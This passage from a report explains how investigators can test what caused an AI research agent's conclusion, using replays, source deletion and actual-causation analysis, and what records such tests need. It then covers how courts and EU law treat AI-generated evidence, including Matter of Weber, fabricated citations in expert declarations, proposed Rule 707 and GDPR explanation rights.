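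Re-running the system shows how it tends to behave but doesn't identify what caused the first run's answer. Even if all 20 runs had given 40%, some could have calculated the figure and others copied it, so the investigator still wouldn't know which happened in the first run.

People also tend to investigate runs with striking results, and some of those results are partly due to luck. *Unsatz* (2026) describes repeated attempts by AI agents at scientific discovery problems. When DeepSeek or Gemini solved a problem on the first attempt, another attempt also solved it in 49 of 70 cases, compared with 16 of 250 when the first attempt failed. A low repeat rate therefore doesn't mean that someone misreported the original run.

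Suppose the investigator then removes the press release and the figure appears in 6 of 20 runs. The rate falls by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 62, so the press release probably makes the conclusion more likely.

If the press release was available in the original run, the probability that the run needed it to reach 40% is between 57% and 100%, taking the estimated rates at face value. Imagine 100 runs with the press release, and the same 100 runs without it but with the same random choices. The figure appears in 70 of the first set and 30 of the second. At most 30 of the 70 could have reached 40% without the press release, so at least 40 of them (57%) needed it. All 70 may have needed it, if the 30 runs that succeeded without it were ones that failed with it. The replays can't show whether the original run was one of those that needed it.

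### When deleting the decisive source changes nothing

An agent can also replace a source that an investigator removes. Suppose that in the original run the agent found a journal abstract with the 40% figure and stopped searching. When the investigator deletes the abstract and re-runs the system, the agent keeps searching, finds the press release and still reports 40%. The deletion test suggests that the abstract didn't matter, although it supplied the figure in the original run.

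Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the abstract had its effect before the backup could. Unlike a duplicate passage in the context, the press release never reached the model in the original run, so testing every combination of the original passages would not reveal the pre-emption.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event and not what usually causes such events. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, a cause has to meet three conditions:

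1. The cause and the result both occurred.
2. If the cause had been different, and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were, the result would not have occurred. The set may be empty.
3. No smaller part of the cause is enough to meet the second condition.

The example needs four variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is whether the abstract is in the context, S is whether the agent searches again, P is whether the press release is in the context, and C is whether the report gives 40%. The agent searches again only if it has no abstract, so S = 1 − A. A second search always finds the press release, so P = S. The report gives 40% if either source is in the context, so C = max(A, P).

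| | Original run | Abstract deleted | Abstract deleted, press release kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract in context (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second search (S) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Press release in context (P) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Report gives 40% (C) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, the investigator holds P at 0, its value in the original run. The 40% then disappears, so the abstract meets the second condition and counts as a cause. The definition allows holding P at 0 only because the press release was absent from the original context.

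The investigator therefore needs a complete record of what entered the context at each step, because they can't tell from a partial log that the press release was absent. The causal model also needs to include the intermediate steps. With only A and C in it, there would be nothing to hold fixed, and the abstract would not count as a cause.

Withholding the press release is harder in practice than in the equations. If the agent's second search returns nothing, it may search again or answer from its training. The investigator can limit the agent to the other pages from the original run, but can't remove what the model learned in training, so the test is inconclusive if the report still gives 40%.

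Changing the figure in the abstract instead of deleting the abstract may avoid the problem. The agent still finds an answer and has no new reason to keep searching, so it usually doesn't use the backup. This works for a figure that the agent copies, but not for a source with a less direct effect, such as a review that led the agent to ignore a contrary trial.

Halpern and Pearl's definition also assumes that the model's random choices stay the same. Few logs record those choices, and reusing the same random numbers helps only partly, because changing the context changes the probabilities that the software applies them to. The investigator usually has to make many altered runs and compare rates. If the 40% appears in 19 of 20 continuations with the abstract, and in 1 of 20 when the investigator removes the abstract and keeps the press release out, the abstract is a very likely cause.

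### The minimum record and what it costs

A developer who wants others to be able to test a run later should save at least the following.

| Save | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot name and date of the run | To request the same version and look up later changes |
| Temperature, random seed if available, reasoning effort and step limits | To repeat the run under the same settings |
| Every prompt in full, including the organisation's instructions | To reproduce the model's input |
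| Every model response, including queries and notes | To play back the run up to any step |
| Snapshots of pages and the exact text the model received | To keep the sources fixed |
| Tool outputs in order, including errors and timeouts | To reproduce what the agent encountered |

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) likewise recommends saving a fixed model identifier with each run. Because a snapshot's behaviour can change, the developer should also save the model's answers to a few standard test questions. Repeating the questions before a replay can reveal changes in the model, though it may miss some.

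Storage is the smallest cost. The coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used 25.58 billion tokens over 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 tokens per run. At four bytes per token, the text of one run takes less than 2 megabytes. Page snapshots take more space. Kosmos reads 1,500 papers in an average run, and at 3 megabytes per paper, the snapshots would take 4.5 gigabytes.

Replays can cost much more. Twenty repeat runs, plus 20 altered runs for each of ten sources, make 220 runs. At 426,000 tokens each, they would use about 94 million tokens and cost about $188 at an assumed $2 per million. Testing a long research run this way could cost many times as much. Continuing from a late step is cheaper because the software doesn't have to repeat the earlier ones.

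Running out of money partway through can also affect the results. In *Unsatz*, the researchers ran out of credit during the repeated attempts and moved 34 of 80 runs to another service. If an investigator switched services between the repeat runs and the altered runs, a difference between the services could look like an effect of deleting the source.

Of the drawbacks of re-running a system, the privacy risk may be the hardest to reduce. Every live replay sends the full prompt to the model provider again, including any private information in it. Removing names before saving the prompt protects people, but it changes the input, so the model may respond differently. An organisation could instead encrypt the full record and delete it after a fixed period. It should plan to finish any replays before it deletes the record and before the provider retires the model.

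## Using a reconstruction as evidence in research, courts and regulation

Whether a full record and repeated runs are worthwhile depends on who will use the reconstruction. A researcher who wants to cite the 40% figure mainly needs to know whether it is true. A judge may have to decide whether a jury can hear the figure, and a person refused credit by an automated system may have a legal right to know why.

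### What researchers want to know

Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, observed 15 researchers who thought aloud while using AI tools. In sessions of 60–90 minutes, the participants looked for papers in Research Rabbit, which follows citation networks, and assessed summaries from Elicit, which uses language models to search and summarise papers.

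Nine of the 15 were concerned about where the tools' information came from. One, a doctoral student in library sciences, didn't know how many databases a tool covered, so he couldn't report his sources with certainty. Another couldn't tell why a tool added particular papers after a search. A developer could address both problems by publishing the list of databases and showing the ranked results.

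Without that information, the participants looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted papers by authors they knew, and eight of the 15 checked names, dates and citations by hand, often more than once. Such checks can show that a source exists and is respectable, but not that the tool used it. One participant asked a tool for its underlying reasoning, but such an answer is only a declared reason.

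The study documents concerns but did not test how often the participants could trace a statement to its source. Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* also notes that the sample was small and that both tools have changed since the sessions.

### Do readers open citations?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

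Most people don't seem to check sources. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Researchers preparing a paper presumably check more often than people doing everyday searches. Still, a developer who adds a detailed provenance display should test whether it helps readers find errors or only makes them more confident.

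### Systematic reviews and journals

In a systematic review, researchers try to find and assess all the evidence on a question by a method that others can repeat. Under PRISMA 2020, the standard reporting checklist, they should give their full search strategy for every database and describe any automation tools they used to select studies. They should also cite studies that seemed eligible but that they excluded, and explain why. In the relapse case, they would have to account for a trial that found no difference.

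A deep research agent is hard to use under these rules. Its log can show which queries it sent, but another run may search differently. Authors can avoid relying on a search that may not be repeatable by running a conventional search and using the agent only to look for papers the conventional search missed. They also need a reason for each exclusion, and an agent that dropped a trial between its notes and its report may not have recorded one.

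Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, issued a joint position on AI in 2025 with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this position, review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and must report any AI use that makes or suggests judgments. The position supports the RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which also cover the duties of developers and publishers. Authors should identify the tool and its version, say what they used it for, and justify its use with evidence of how well it performs.

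Evidence of performance describes the tool in general. Someone still has to compare the two relapse counts in this review with the papers.

Medical journals have a simpler rule for the finished claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to disclose their use of AI and doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source. An author who learned of the 40% reduction from a research tool must therefore cite the two papers and defend the calculation. The claim then depends little on how the tool arrived at the figure. The tool's process still matters for judging whether the search was complete, because the tool may have found contrary evidence that the author never saw.

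### Matter of Weber

Courts have begun to deal with experts who can't say how an AI tool produced a number. One example is a New York judge's ruling in *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024). Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust, objected to the way his aunt had managed it, arguing that she should have sold a house in the Bahamas much earlier instead of keeping it until 2022.

His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what this had cost the trust by assuming a sale in 2004 and calculating what $250,000 would have earned in a Vanguard index fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. At the hearing, he couldn't remember what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it worked.

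Schopf then used a court computer to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the same fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

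The three answers are within about 0.3% of each other. The period is 16 years and one month, so the average yearly return r behind each answer follows from:

value = 250,000 × (1 + r)^16.08

This gives 8.64%, 8.65% and 8.66%. Closer agreement wouldn't have shown that the figure was right, because Copilot could have used the same wrong return every time. Multiplying out the fund's published annual returns checks the figure directly and requires no knowledge of Copilot.

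The court's test also couldn't reconstruct what Ranson had done, because it repeated Schopf's own question. Ranson's prompt may have specified different dates or asked about fees and taxes, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot in the meantime. A saved copy of Ranson's conversation would have shown what he asked and what Copilot answered, but not necessarily where Copilot got its numbers.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The answer was that experts should verify them first, and Schopf inferred that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. That may well be true, but a model's description of itself is weak evidence about how it calculates.

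Ranson's use of Copilot didn't decide the case, because Schopf had already rejected his testimony for other reasons. For example, Ranson had started his calculation more than three years too early and had relied on an outdated version of the relevant law.

Schopf nevertheless set a rule for AI evidence. Before lawyers introduce evidence generated by an AI system, they have to disclose that it was, and the evidence should go through a Frye hearing, in which the court decides whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. Ranson insisted that his field accepts the use of Copilot for expert reports, but he couldn't name a publication that said so. Schopf contrasted this with People v. Wakefield, in which New York's highest court allowed evidence from DNA software after experts had explained the software's mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles.

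A Frye hearing in Weber might establish that Copilot is generally good at such calculations, but it wouldn't recover Ranson's prompt. The scope of the disclosure duty is also unclear. Schopf distinguishes evidence that AI generates from material a person prepares with its help, and the rule mentions only generated evidence. An expert who uses a chatbot just to check a calculation might argue that the duty doesn't apply.

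### False citations in expert declarations

In Kohls v. Ellison, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state's expert submitted a declaration that cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for another. The expert, Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, explained that he had used GPT-4o to help draft the text. He had left the word "cite" in his notes as a reminder to add references, and he believed the model had inserted invented ones in those places.

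In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She held that the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court, though she didn't object to using AI for research. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

Hancock stood by the substance of his declaration. If his account is right, he wrote the main points before the model added the references, so the invented articles can't have influenced those points. But the court had to decide whether it could rely on a sworn document, and an honest explanation of the errors couldn't show that Hancock had checked the document before signing it.

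A citation can also be false when the source is real. In Concord Music Group v. Anthropic (2025), a data scientist at Anthropic submitted a declaration that cited an article with the correct link but the wrong title and authors. According to the company's lawyers, a colleague had found the article with an ordinary search and then asked Claude to format the reference. A federal magistrate judge in California struck the paragraph containing the citation. The trace of the search would have shown that the article was real, but a reader relying on the printed title and authors would have looked for an article that doesn't exist.

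### Must an expert hand over the prompts?

According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), only a handful of courts have decided which of an expert's prompts and other AI-related work the other side can see, and they did so under existing rules.

In US federal civil cases, an expert's report must include the facts or data the expert considered in forming an opinion. If the expert used an AI tool, the other side can argue that this includes the tool's answers and the prompts that produced them. But the rules also protect draft reports, and the expert may argue that a conversation with a chatbot was part of drafting. If the chatbot supplied a figure and edited the paragraph around it, the same conversation could fall under both rules.

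Lawyers' prompts may have stronger protection. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, authors sued over the use of their books in training, and their lawyers had tested ChatGPT before filing. In 2024, a federal judge in California treated the prompts as protected work product and didn't require the lawyers to disclose the tests they had left out of the complaint. There are good reasons to protect a lawyer's preparation, but the other side then sees only the chosen outputs and can't tell how many attempts it took to get them. If an expert could also withhold runs, a figure that appeared in one run out of 20 would look as reliable as one that appeared in all of them.

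Ontario may require much more disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules under which parties would disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The rules would also cover AI output in expert reports. As of mid-November 2026, the proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during consultation that courts could already apply existing rules to AI evidence.

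An expert who saves their prompts can easily meet the requirement to disclose them. Training methods are harder to disclose, because a user of a commercial model knows only what its developer has published.

### Rule 702 and the gap it leaves

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that offers an expert has to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
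- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case

The rule also covers an expert's use of AI to reach an opinion. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. In an abstract excerpted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

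The federal committee responsible for these rules published a proposed new rule, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. It applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Such evidence would have had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

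In the relapse case, a company might want to show a jury a research tool's report containing the 40% figure. Comparing relapse rates across two studies is work for an expert, so Rule 707 would probably have applied. An employee who had only typed the question and printed the report couldn't have avoided Rule 702 by presenting the report.

### Arguments over Rule 707

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should have to meet the same standards. Otherwise, a party could avoid those standards by offering the output without an expert.

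Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported this aim but argued that the text would probably have the opposite effect and encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for using AI output without an expert can look like permission to do without one. The committee later addressed this in a draft note, saying that the rule isn't meant to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts.

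Critics also doubted that parties would offer such technical evidence without an expert. Testimony in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) described this as improbable and risky for the parties. But *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, among others, said it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Criminal defendants often have little money for experts, so even a few such cases could do serious harm.

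Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted a requirement to notify the other side in advance. Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence should always need an expert to explain it to be admissible, or whether independent tests of the system could be enough.

### The revised rule and its postponement

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

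The committee decided not to publish this version for comment. It first wanted technical and legal experts to examine the draft in the autumn and help it decide whether a rule was needed. Panels met in Boston on 15 October and, according to Baker Botts, struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software.

The draft's definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spreadsheet that projects the value of an investment arguably fits, although few people would call it AI. But a narrower definition might leave out software whose errors are just as hard to detect.

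The proposal has since lost momentum. In *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 702 still applies whenever an expert relies on AI.

The title of Bellin's article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, suggests using the hearsay rules instead. These generally exclude statements made outside court, because the other side can't question the person who made them. According to Furman's report, the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, since nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But that could equally be a reason to exclude the output.

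### Reliability and origin

The revised draft came with a note on what courts should consider. The note is useful even without the rule because it shows what kind of evidence a court might want about an AI system. The table applies the note to the 40% figure.

| Consideration in the draft note | Evidence about the 40% figure | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs sufficient? | The two papers, and whether their patients were comparable | The run |
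| Has anyone validated the process in similar circumstances? | The tool's accuracy on other comparisons of medical studies | The tool |
| What records does the system keep or delete, and can others reproduce or audit the output? | The trace, page snapshots and repeat runs | The run and the tool |
| Have independent evaluators tested the system, and can the opponent get access? | Outside audits and research licences | The tool |
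| Does the opponent know enough about how and why the process works? | The method, and the information a human expert would have to disclose | The run and the tool |

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. A court should usually reject their output, but the party offering it can overcome this presumption, for example by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and present validation studies with a low error rate. A court could therefore find a conclusion reliable without knowing how the system reached it.

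This is reasonable, and courts accept much human expertise on similar terms. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease correctly without being able to describe every step. But validation studies apply to a conclusion only if the system reached it by the process the studies tested. If in this run the tool copied "40%" from an advertisement for another drug, its success rate at calculating such reductions is no evidence for that figure. The trace alone may show this, for example if the relevant papers never entered the model's context.

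A faithful reconstruction can also harm the case of the party that presents it. If it showed that the figure came from combining patients followed for two years with patients followed for one, the court would have good reason to exclude the figure as evidence that the treatment works.

Rule 702 also leaves room for uncertainty, because a judge only has to find it more likely than not that the rule's requirements are met. An investigator who estimates a 70% chance that a tool calculated the figure from the right papers may meet this standard on that point. A scientist who wants to explain the tool's behaviour would probably want more certainty.

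### Explaining decisions about individuals in the EU

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but mainly for decisions about themselves. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what this means.

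In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

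The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible. The court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual test, much like changing the number of relapses in a source and checking whether the model's answer changes.

A company using a fixed scoring formula can recalculate once to see whether a different input would have changed its decision, but with a language model it would have to run the original and altered applications many times and compare the rejection rates. Suppose a model rejects an applicant in 16 of 20 runs with the original income and in 6 of 20 with a higher one. Income evidently affects the outcome, but the company couldn't truthfully tell the applicant that the higher income would have led to approval.

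Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates, and companies generally have to keep them for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require logs detailed enough to trace one sentence to its sources.

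Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Article 12 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that applies from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on it in practice until the postponed rules apply.

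Most conclusions from research tools, such as a statement that a treatment cut relapses by 40%, aren't decisions about a person, so neither the GDPR right nor Article 86 entitles readers to an explanation. If an employer used a research tool to investigate job applicants and rejected one because of its report, Article 86 might require the employer to explain what part the report played. The applicant would also want to know which web page had led the tool to a damaging claim, and the employer could answer only if someone had kept the trace.
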